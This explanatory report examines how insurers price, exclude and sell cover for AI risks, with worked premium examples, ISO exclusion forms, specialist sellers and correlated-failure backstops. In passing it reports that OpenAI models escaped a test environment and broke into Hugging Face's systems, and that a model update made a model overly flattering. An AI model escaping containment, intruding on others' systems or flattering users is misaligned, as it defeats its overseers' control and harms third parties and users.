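The insurer can also ask how large the weight would have to be to change its decision. A price of $1,190 is $190 above the expected loss per policy. An unlisted cause with a 10 percent chance of a claim would add $9,000 to the expected loss if it were real, so a weight of 2.1 percent would use up the $190. Experts who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree that it is well above 2 percent. The policy limit also helps, because it caps the insurer's loss at $100,000 per customer however bad the unlisted cause is.

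In *Technical provisions and internal models for general insurers* (2014), Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) tells insurers to allow for *events not in data* when they set aside money for future claims. It considers a simple percentage uplift without justification inadequate. The PRA avoids the term "extreme events" because an event can be missing from the data without being extreme.

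The insurance market Lloyd's of London has encouraged a more systematic method, which Krvavych (2015) examines. It treats past claims as showing only part of the true distribution and raises the estimate to allow for the rest. Insurers usually assume a *lognormal* distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. If the data show only the lowest 99 percent of the curve, the estimate should rise by 9 percent when a loss at the 95th percentile is about 5 times the median, and by 58 percent when it is about 27 times the median. The method therefore replaces an arbitrary percentage with an assumption about the tail, which cannot be checked without the missing data. Krvavych proposes an alternative that does not assume a particular distribution.

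### Reporting the distributions separately

Analysts can also keep the distributions separate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends applying Paté-Cornell's 1996 scale to AI risk. The scale runs from identifying only the worst case to presenting a family of curves that show the probability of each level of harm, along with how much confidence the analyst has in each curve. Bradley's nested sets of models serve a similar purpose.

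Reporting the curves separately keeps information that an average would hide. If half the curves say that a loss is nearly impossible and half say that it is likely, the average describes a moderate risk that no expert believes in. But an insurer has to quote one price, so someone must eventually combine the curves. Readers may also choose the curve they like. The oil experts published all 12 scenarios and warned readers not to treat the main one as a forecast, but many people seem to have ignored the warning. Draper advises publishing the separate distributions and their weights alongside the combined result, so that readers can check whether the combination is sensible.

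### Who should add the caution?

The chance that a model is wrong belongs in the experts' distribution because it is part of an honest forecast. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) mathematically separates that chance from the decision maker's dislike of it. One part of its rule describes how likely each model seems, another describes the decision maker's attitude to that ambiguity, and a third describes how much the decision maker fears that none of the models is right.

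Experts should report what they believe separately from any safety margin, because several people may use the same forecast. Suppose an expert believes that the yearly chance of a loss is 1 percent but reports 2 percent to be safe. The insurer may charge too much, and the customer may spend money on preventing this loss that would have done more good elsewhere. Nobody can check the expert's calibration either, because the reported number is not what the expert believes. A single padded figure also can't suit every use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that a cautious upper estimate may suit a regulator that is setting a safety limit, while a lower or approximate one may be enough for choosing between precautions.

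In practice, belief and caution can be hard to separate. The weight for an unlisted cause is partly a guess, and a nervous expert will choose a larger one. Experts also have a reason to pad their estimates if they expect a manager to ignore their doubts and charge the lowest price consistent with the estimates. And they may know about likely model failures that the insurer would never discover. These are good reasons to make experts describe their doubts in detail, but not to let them hide a margin in the probability. An expert who thinks a model understates large losses should say so and give a wider distribution. Whoever will bear the loss can then decide whether to charge more than that distribution requires.

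### Three margins for one doubt

The repeated adjustment that Kunreuther and colleagues warned about gets worse when a reinsurer adds its own margin to those of the actuary and the underwriter. If each adds 25 percent, an expected loss of $1,000 becomes a price of $1,953, an increase of 95 percent, although none of them wanted more than 25 percent. If the expert had also added 25 percent to the original probability, the increase would be 144 percent.

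The 95 percent increase assumes that the reinsurer's margin applies to the whole price. If the reinsurer covers only the part of the risk that accounts for 40 percent of the price, the total increase is about 72 percent. A reinsurer can reasonably charge for its share of the doubt because its capital is at risk too, but the insurer should then remove its own margin from that share. The surveys did not test whether margins build up this way, because each group priced its risks separately. Kunreuther and colleagues add that underwriters who see reinsurers behave cautiously may feel more justified in doing the same.

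Their remedy is for actuaries to tell underwriters what adjustments they have made, and for underwriters to record their own. Here is a possible pricing sheet for the running example, with a 1 percent weight for the unlisted cause.

| Item | Per policy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the listed models | $1,000 | Experts and actuary |
| Allowance for an unlisted cause | $90 | Experts and actuary |
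| Cost of capital | $1,000 | Actuary, using the survival constraint |
| Extra charge for disliking the remaining doubt | An amount with a written reason | Underwriter |

If an underwriter added 25 percent "because the model might be wrong", the sheet would show that the price already includes $90 and most of the capital cost for that reason. The sheet works less well between companies, because a reinsurer may not want to reveal how it set its price. The insurer could still ask the reinsurer to quote twice, once for the actual risk and once as if the probability were known, and compare the two quotes with its own sheet.

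## How are insurers pricing and excluding AI risks in 2026?

In late 2026 most business insurance policies neither include nor exclude losses involving AI. Large American insurers have been getting regulators' permission to exclude them, and a small group of firms sells AI cover separately, with limits of up to about $50 million per customer. Published limits and descriptions of tests don't show how large an ambiguity load these firms charge.

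### Silent cover

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer bad advice and the customer sues. The company's professional liability policy covers mistakes in its work and does not mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay. This unstated coverage is called *silent cover*. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), traditional policies have absorbed AI losses because they did not exclude them.

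Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of silent cover to the NotPetya malware of 2017, after which Lloyd's of London told its market to state explicitly in property policies, by 2020, whether cyber losses were covered.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found in September 2026 that the largest group of American insurers had taken no position on AI, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. RAND used regulatory filings to identify the insurers that exclude AI, and inferred by elimination which ones had taken no position. It warned that policies that are silent on AI make disputes more likely, because a customer may reasonably expect cover under wording not written with AI in mind.

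The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* lists cyber, general liability and directors' and officers' cover among the main policies involved. AIUC also described the risks as largely unpriced and often unnoticed by insurers, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it gains if insurers worry about silent cover.

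An insurer with silent cover may have charged nothing for AI, not even the expected loss. In the running example of 1,000 policies, an AI tool that raised each customer's yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 1 to 1.2 percent would add $200 to the expected yearly loss per policy, more than the $190 risk load. The price would reflect this increase only as AI claims entered the ordinary loss history.

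### The new exclusions

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers start from. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

| ISO form | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
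|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Lyons reports that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code. The scope of the exclusion depends on how courts interpret "arising out of". Leung and colleagues sorted AI risks into 55 types and found that the published ISO wording directly excludes only three, but they expect the forms to apply much more broadly in practice.

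W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, has gone further with its form PC 51380, which applies to directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability. Leung and colleagues count 39 of their 55 risks as excluded under it. One Berkley filing bars cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse a claim merely because the person suing alleged that AI was involved. RAND's researchers found that Berkley's exclusion would also apply when shareholders sue an executive for exaggerating the company's AI abilities or for not disclosing its use of AI.

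### How many insurers exclude AI?

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. They include subsidiaries of Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway. In April the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

These figures count permissions, which insurers might not use. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expects this to become clear only as customers renew their policies.

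Insurers can also reduce AI cover without excluding it, by setting a lower limit for AI losses within an ordinary policy. In a hypothetical case, a company with $10 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it available for an AI failure. Counts of AI exclusions would not include these lower limits.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, published a chart that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those combinations pair a policy with a risk it was never meant to cover, such as crime insurance with a patent dispute. The chart is therefore better evidence that companies need several policies than that insurers have recently withdrawn coverage.

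More exclusions are likely. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that ISO was drafting wording for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

### Who sells AI cover

The specialist products differ mainly in what triggers a payment. The table is based on CSIS and on Leung and colleagues, who warn that sellers' public descriptions may overstate what the contracts cover.

| Seller | Cover | Available since |
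|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performs worse than an agreed level | 2018 |
| Armilla | AI underperformance, false or inaccurate output, and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | April 2025 |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, up to $50 million | July 2025 |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI | January 2026 |
| AXA XL | An addition to cyber policies for companies that develop or run their own generative AI | October 2024 |

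Armilla and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers pay the claims. Chaucer and Axis Capital are among the insurers that pay claims on Armilla's policies, so they must trust Armilla's pricing as well as their own judgement.

AXA XL's product does not cover companies that only use someone else's AI service, such as ChatGPT. CSIS points out that these companies are the most likely to need cover but are also harder to underwrite, because they can't inspect the model they depend on. Other insurers have added AI wording to their ordinary products. Coalition, a cyber insurer, covers some fraudulent payment instructions that use deepfakes, and the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026.

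The developers of the largest models have not been able to buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single case about the books it used in training. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls this the largest copyright settlement in history.

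In China, by contrast, the government is pushing insurers to cover AI risks. Guidelines from March 2026 name AI as a priority for specialised insurance, and the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for companies whose AI-generated content infringes someone's rights.

### Setting a price without claims

Munich Re uses tests of the model in place of the missing claims history. The underwriter and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. The customer is typically a company that has guaranteed the model's performance to its own clients.

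A hypothetical example shows what an insurer can learn from testing. A developer guarantees that its document-checking model will make errors in no more than 3 percent of cases, and the insurer agrees to pay $1,000 for each error beyond that limit. In a test on 2,000 documents, the model makes 40 errors, or 2 percent. If next year's 10,000 documents are like those in the test, the insurer has a less than 1 percent chance of paying anything, and its expected payout is about $100.

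But the documents may change. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that they do, and that the error rate then rises to 5 percent. The model would make 500 errors, 200 more than the guarantee allows, and the insurer would owe $200,000. This possibility adds $10,000 to the expected payout, so nearly all of the price depends on the chance of a change, which the test did not measure. If that chance were 1 percent, it would add $2,000, and if it were 10 percent, $20,000.

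Policies of this kind have an advantage over liability cover because errors are frequent and easy to count. An insurer that checks the error rate every month can build a useful record within a year, while a lawsuit may take several years to produce a claim.

AIUC relies on audits, combining insurance with certification against its own standard, AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). An audit helps to set a price if companies that pass have fewer losses than those that fail. AIUC has sold cover only since 2025, so it has had little time to find out whether they do.

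Armilla says it examines a system's architecture, training data, use and controls, and follows trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts. It argues that insurers' usual reliance on past claims is backward-looking. That is a fair criticism for a technology that changes this fast, but evaluating a system does not by itself give a probability of loss, so someone still has to judge how often a system with those features will lead to a claim.

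Policies like Testudo's pay when someone sues, so the obvious place to start pricing them is the number of lawsuits. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a March 2026 report with counts that Testudo helped to compile. New lawsuits over generative AI in the United States rose 59 percent between 2023 and 2024, and 137 percent between 2024 and 2025. An underwriter would plan for 1.6 times as many lawsuits next year at the earlier growth rate, or 2.4 times as many at the later one. The number of companies using AI also grew, so the risk for any one company rose by less than the number of lawsuits.

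### Can the ambiguity load be measured?

Nobody can measure an ambiguity load from limits, triggers and test methods. Measuring one requires either a premium and an expected loss for the same policy, as investors have for catastrophe bonds, or one seller's quotes for two AI systems that differ only in how well people understand them.

In the Geneva Association report *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) find that insurers who extend their policies to AI often charge more and set lower limits. The higher premium could reflect expected losses, the cost of capital, insurers' dislike of the uncertainty, or some combination of these.

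In the same report's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, more than 90 percent saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. For a company that pays $100,000 a year for its existing cover, an extra 10 percent is $10,000. That equals the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of a $1 million AI claim, leaving nothing for capital, expenses or an ambiguity load. Demand was higher among companies that had already had serious AI failures, a possible sign of adverse selection.

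An insurer that doubts its estimate can also set a low coverage limit instead of a high price, as the nuclear pools did. The customer then bears any loss above the limit.

### The first loss data

RAND's study contains the most detailed early counts. In one public database, it found 713 incidents involving generative AI, of which 599, or 84 percent, concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Lawsuits over generative AI were mostly about how companies built their models. Of the 249 that RAND found in another database, 150, or 60 percent, alleged that developers had infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly. RAND cautions that nobody has fully confirmed the incidents in such databases.

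Other counts differ considerably from RAND's. Testudo's report with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found more than 700 generative AI lawsuits in the United States between 2020 and 2025, of which 11.9 percent were patent cases and 11.2 percent were copyright cases. CSIS also cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against American businesses in 2025 alone. The totals probably differ because the researchers counted different things. An insurer that based its prices on RAND's lawsuits would see AI mainly as a copyright risk for developers, unlike one that used Gallagher Re's.

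None of these counts is a loss history in the actuary's sense, because they record events but not the number of companies exposed to them. A hundred lawsuits in a year would mean a 1 percent chance of being sued if 10,000 companies were exposed, but a 0.01 percent chance if a million were.

Businesses that use other companies' AI also barely appear in RAND's data, although they are the main customers for most AI cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. This may be because, as the insurer Allianz believes, many AI losses appear under cyber, product or directors' liability, and most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. AI is the second-biggest business risk in Allianz's annual ranking but isn't among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims,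 Allianz Says*. Employees may also have used AI tools without approval, which makes AI's part in a loss hard to trace. The number of real AI losses is therefore probably higher than the claims data show, but those data don't show how much higher.

The sizes of the known losses are also hard to use. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The average of these three is about $508 million and the median is $25 million. Neither figure would help an underwriter price cover for a mid-sized company, because the average depends almost entirely on one case against an AI developer.

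### The reasons insurers give

Insurers and commentators most often give a lack of data as the reason. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and reported that most answers about AI reflected opinion rather than data. More claims would help, but last year's claims may be a poor guide to a model that changes every few months. Gallagher Re added in a June 2026 analysis that underwriters can't properly evaluate the newest models because developers restrict access to some and the public tests have become too easy.

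Insurers would fear losses that strike many customers at once even if they had perfect data. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Thousands of companies in unrelated industries now depend on a handful of models, so a single defect could lead to claims under many types of policy. Lyons gives the smaller example of an AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices. A court ruling that makes a common practice illegal could also cause losses for everyone who had adopted it, which RAND calls a "legal shock". Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers a single failure affecting the customers of many insurers.

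Insurers also say that they can't tell who will be liable. The broker WTW expects disputes among model developers, data providers and the firms that install or use AI systems, according to a report described in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*. Contracts settle some of these questions in the developers' favour. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, although OpenAI does protect customers against intellectual property claims. A customer that paid $50,000 in that period and lost a $5 million lawsuit over its chatbot's medical advice could recover at most 1 percent of the loss from OpenAI.

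Sometimes no contract settles who should pay for an AI loss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no such contract with OpenAI. Even when it is clear who should pay, it may be unclear which insurance policy covers the loss. In September the insurer AXA XL described four AI losses, including a payment fraud using a deepfake and an outage at a major AI provider. It concluded that such losses may not fit one category of risk, as Hinton (2026) reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

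Jia and colleagues put more weight on a fourth problem, that customers know much more about their use of AI than insurers do. The Lloyd's survey found that insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business, and collect little information about it. An insurer could narrow this gap by asking more questions or inspecting the customer's systems, as the specialist sellers do. A shared defect in a model would be harder to find that way, because the customer doesn't know about it either.

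## Is insurers' caution about AI risks justified?

Insurers have good reason to fear a failure in an AI model that thousands of their customers share, but much less reason to refuse cover for the small mistakes of one company's chatbot. If a catastrophe would cost more than insurers could ever pay, refusing to cover it is sensible even for an insurer that isn't averse to ambiguity, but insurers' prices are then of little use to a regulator deciding how much to fear the catastrophe.

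| Kind of loss | What an ambiguity-neutral insurer would also charge for or do | What only ambiguity aversion would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent small errors by one firm's system | Add to the price until error counts arrive, and inspect the customer | A load that stays high after months of counts, or refusal to cover a well-tested system |
| One failure that hits every user of a shared model | Charge for the capital needed to pay everyone at once | A higher price than for a known probability with the same average |
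| A catastrophe beyond insurers' capital | Refuse, or set a low limit | Very little |

### Frequent small errors

Captive International's *Lockton Re warns that AI is reshaping insured risks* describes a typical case in which a customer service chatbot promises warranty terms the company doesn't offer. There is no security breach, and each mistake costs little.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot handles 20,000 refund requests a year, and each wrong promise costs $200. The insurer thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 2 percent. The average is about 0.87 percent, so the expected loss is about $34,700 a year, compared with $20,000 at the middle estimate. An ambiguity-neutral insurer would charge 73 percent more than the middle estimate implies.

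That extra charge is justified only for a short time. After three months the chatbot has handled 5,000 requests, and the insurer would expect 5, 25 or 100 errors, depending on which rate is right. A count near 25 practically rules out the other two rates. The insurer can then drop the extra charge, unless the retailer switches to a different model.

Adverse selection also justifies some caution, because the retailer knows its own record of complaints. The insurer can ask for that record, test the chatbot, or make the retailer pay the first part of each claim. But a $10,000 audit would cost half as much as a $20,000 expected loss, so an insurer may reasonably turn away very small customers. Shared exposure matters less here, though an update to a model that several customers use may raise all their error rates at once.

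The public evidence on these errors is mildly encouraging. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and use by about 350 percent, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. An insurer whose customers matched those trends would have had to quadruple a flat price per company, but could have cut a price per unit of use by four-fifths. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

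Leung and colleagues judge that two common problems meet all six of their tests for an insurable risk. One is hallucination, in which a model confidently makes false statements, and the other is drift, in which its accuracy declines as conditions change. They also report a comparison of insurers' public offers with 3,054 AI incidents. Seven products covered drift, which had no recorded incidents, but only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers may prefer losses they can measure to losses that happen often. But drift rarely makes the news, so its absence from public databases doesn't prove that it is rare.

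### One failure that hits every user

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of business deployments of large AI models. A flaw in one provider's model could reach all of its customers within hours. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made a widely used model too flattering, and withdrew it a week later after finding that it could reinforce users' delusions.

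Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $100,000 each. All of them depend on one model, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that the model fails and costs every company its full limit. The expected loss is $2,000 per policy. The cost of capital adds $10,000, as it did for the earlier event that hit all 1,000 policyholders, so the price before expenses is $12,000.

If the companies are instead split evenly among three providers that fail independently, the chance of two failures in one year is about 0.12 percent, which is below the 1-in-200 limit. The insurer then needs capital for only one provider's customers, and the price falls to about $5,300.

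An ambiguity-neutral insurer would charge the same two prices if each provider's chance of failure were equally likely to be 0.2 or 3.8 percent, since the average is still 2 percent. If the insurer's best estimate were 1 percent and its average 2 percent, correcting for that skew would raise the first price only from $11,000 to $12,000. Adverse selection hardly matters, because customers know no more than the insurer about a hidden flaw in someone else's model. Nearly all of the load comes from shared exposure, and would be there even if everyone knew the probability.

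Leung and colleagues may be too pessimistic in concluding that no customer would pay a premium large enough to cover the full correlated loss. A price of $5,300 is about 2.7 times the expected loss, which is close to the long-run multiple on catastrophe bonds, and insurers have been willing to pay that multiple for protection against hurricanes. But the example assumes that providers fail independently, which would not hold if all the providers' models shared a weakness or a court ruling made everyone who uses them liable. On the other hand, many developers of AI applications keep a second provider as a backup, which would reduce the losses.

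An insurer can also limit this exposure without refusing to cover AI. If it caps payments for a provider's failure at $10,000 per company, the price for that part of the policy falls from $12,000 to $1,200. Trout and colleagues think the risk of many customers claiming at once is currently low, or can be managed by excluding only this kind of loss, but they expect it to grow quickly.

### A catastrophe beyond insurers' capital

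Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurance is limited to roughly $50 billion for a single event. They expect almost no private cover above that for disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure.

Insurers would have to refuse to cover a $1 trillion AI loss even if they knew its probability exactly, because the industry couldn't pay the claim, so refusing is not evidence of ambiguity aversion. An insurer could still cover a small first layer of the loss, say $100 million. The price of that layer should depend on the average of the probability estimates, which is likely to be well above the middle estimate because experts differ so much. The price would therefore have to be unusually high before anyone could be sure that ambiguity aversion was responsible.

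### When the risk changes faster than the data

The strongest argument for caution is that insurers can't learn a probability that keeps changing. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. CSIS cites Gallagher Re's estimate that the time attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

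Events in Japan in autumn 2026 are a good example. The table uses monthly counts of data breaches from unauthorised access, taken from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a bulletin from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
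| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

An insurer that used the 1,264 breach reports from April to September to forecast the first 16 days of October would have expected about 110. If breaches were independent and occurred at a steady rate, 1,264 reports would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 3 percent. But the forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than seven, and more data from the same six months would not have improved it.

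Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, which are good at finding and exploiting weak points. It also reports a growing number of cases in which one attack on a cloud provider affects many companies. These companies share the exposure whether or not they use AI themselves, so an insurer that excludes only its customers' own use of AI would still have to pay for many such attacks.

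The size of the jump is uncertain. The regulator's figures are preliminary, and a company and its contractor may both report the same breach. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, counts 193 incidents at Japanese companies in October, about 2.4 times the September number, while the regulator's daily rate rose fivefold. Even the smaller rise would be serious for a cyber insurer. American cyber insurers recently paid out 53 percent of premiums in claims, so a doubling of claims would have cost them more than their premium income.

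The change was mostly in how often breaches happened. Among reports that gave the number of people affected, the share with more than 100,000 was 5 percent from April to September and 7 percent in October. But nearly a quarter of the October reports gave no number, so the true share could be higher.

### How quickly claims data lose value

A simple model of a drifting risk shows how fast old data become useless. Suppose an insurer has *n* claims, and the underlying claim rate typically moves up or down by a proportion *s* each month. After *t* months, the variance of the insurer's estimate, measured as a proportion of the rate (strictly, on a logarithmic scale), is roughly:

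**variance = 1/n + s² × t**

The first term comes from having few claims and the second from the age of the data. With 100 claims and a typical monthly change of 20 percent, the variance after a year is 0.01 + 0.48, or 0.49. Its square root is 0.7, so the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Having 10,000 claims would reduce the variance only to 0.48, so the extra claims would barely improve the estimate.

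Such an insurer should charge more even if it is not averse to ambiguity, because the average of a rate that can double or halve is higher than its middle value, in this case by about 28 percent. If the insurer can change its price every three months, the justified increase falls to about 7 percent. Shorter policies therefore remove much of the problem, though customers may not want a price that changes every quarter.

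This model assumes gradual change, so a fivefold jump within a month, like the one in Japan, is practically impossible in it. The insurer has to account for jumps separately. A 10 percent chance that claims will be five times as high next year adds 40 percent to the expected loss. The jump would also affect most customers at once, so the insurer would need more capital. A large load for AI-assisted attacks is therefore easy to justify without ambiguity aversion.

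The argument is weaker for losses that insurers can count every month, such as those from a chatbot's errors, because loss data can arrive faster than the risk changes. Trout and colleagues would replace old claims data with frequent tests of the current system. They suggest *performance evaluations*, which measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, and *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail. These tests give good evidence about a system's errors but can't measure how many criminals will attack it next year.

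Jia and colleagues recommend that insurers begin with small trial policies and learn from the claims, as they did with cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work, because the claims data will always be out of date. Both may be right about different losses, since trial policies seem well suited to chatbot errors but much less so to AI-assisted attacks.

### The case that insurers are biased

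Blanket exclusions are the best evidence of bias, because they remove cover for small, bounded and testable losses as well as dangerous ones. An insurer worried about a shared failure could exclude only losses that start with a model provider. If it excludes every claim that involves AI, the retailer in the earlier example loses cover for $200 mistakes that the insurer could have counted. Leung and colleagues describe many exclusions as a choice by particular insurers, since other insurers cover the same losses.

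Some of these exclusions have better explanations. Insurers did not have AI agents in mind when they priced their older policies, and Trout and colleagues consider it prudent to move the risk into separate policies, as insurers did with cyberattacks. They also point out that an insurer can't enforce a narrow exclusion for provider failures unless the customer keeps detailed logs. Without logs, it may be impossible to tell whether the provider's model or the customer's own settings caused a loss. A blanket exclusion avoids that dispute, but it leaves the customer uninsured in both cases.

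An exclusion in one policy is weak evidence of bias if the customer can buy the cover elsewhere at a reasonable price. The evidence would be much stronger if insurers refused to cover a tested AI system under any type of policy, at any price. Even then, the reason might be fear of blame or the cost of underwriting a small market rather than ambiguity aversion.

Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. According to CSIS, they noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expected a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. If they are right, the present exclusions are a normal stage in that development, though some companies would still be without cover in the meantime.

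### What each mistake costs

Too much caution leaves companies to bear losses that insurers could have spread. The largest AI developers can set aside their own money, and EconoFact reports that some have considered using investors' funds to insure themselves. Small companies usually can't, and some customers won't sign contracts with uninsured suppliers. Companies may also think they have cover when they don't. CSIS reports that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

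AIUC estimates that weak insurance could reduce yearly US output by about $200 billion, or about half a percent, ten years from now. It started from an International Monetary Fund forecast and changed one input, a score for how well prepared the country is for AI. The estimate is little more than a guess because it depends on AIUC's assumption about how much insurance would change that score.

Too little caution can bankrupt insurers, which leaves their other customers without cover for fires and injuries. It can also lead insurers to withdraw cover suddenly, as they did after September 11. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of output if insurers and investors then pulled out of AI together.

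Invented numbers can illustrate how the two mistakes compare. Suppose exclusions deprive 100,000 small companies of cover worth $500 a year to each after premiums, a total loss of $50 million a year. Suppose also that without the exclusions a shared failure would bankrupt an insurer and leave $600 million of claims unpaid. The exclusions are then worthwhile only if such a failure would otherwise happen more than once every 12 years on average. If four-fifths of the lost value comes from ordinary errors, excluding only provider failures would cost $10 million a year and give the same protection, so it would be worthwhile even if the failure happened once in 60 years. A narrow exclusion is better than a blanket one however likely the failure is, provided that insurers can enforce it.

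### Why a regulator's caution is a different question

An insurer's loss is limited by its policies and, in the worst case, by its own capital, but the public's loss has no such limit. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, of which insurers would have to pay $5 billion. Suppose also that its yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 percent, for an average of 0.55 percent. The table shows what a safety rule that halved the chance would be worth.

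| | Insurers | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $5 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $27.5 million | $5.5 billion |
| Expected saving from halving the chance | $13.75 million | $2.75 billion |

If the rule cost $1.5 billion a year, insurers would never pay for it, but the public should accept it. This conclusion uses only the average probability, so it does not depend on ambiguity aversion. At the lower probability, the rule would save $0.5 billion, less than its cost, so the possibility that the higher probability is right is what justifies the rule.

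A low price for insuring AI risks therefore does not mean that a catastrophe is unlikely, because the price covers only the losses that the insurer would have to pay. A high price does not mean that a catastrophe is likely either, because an insurer may charge a great deal for cover against a shared failure that would cost the country little.

A regulator also has better reason to be cautious than an insurer. Shareholders can reduce their risk by investing in many insurers, but a country has no similar way to diversify, and some disasters are irreversible. However, caution does not always favour stricter rules. The benefits of AI, such as better medicines, are uncertain too, and a regulator that considered only the worst harms AI could cause would be ignoring the possible losses from restricting it.

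Some proposals would make developers pay more of the public cost. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, which would make a company pay even if it had not been careless. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory cover modelled on that for nuclear power. Such rules would give insurers a reason to inspect developers, but only for damage up to the compulsory limit, and premiums would not reflect the danger above it.

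### Proposals for a backstop

A *backstop* is a government promise to pay losses above a set amount. Leung and colleagues compare six ways to handle the failure of a shared model, in the order they expect each to develop.

| Arrangement | What would trigger it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers promise to cover some customer claims | A claim under the contract | Providers won't accept unlimited liability |
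| Customers keep a second provider | An outage or a failed test | The backup has to work in practice |
| Similar companies insure each other | Members' claims | It suits only companies with similar risks |
| Insurers form a reinsurance pool | Claims linked to a named provider's failure | It is hard to define who should belong |
| Investors buy catastrophe bonds | An outage, a withdrawn model or a set level of claims | The trigger may not match the actual losses |
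| The government provides a backstop | An official declaration and a minimum total loss | Insurers may take less care |

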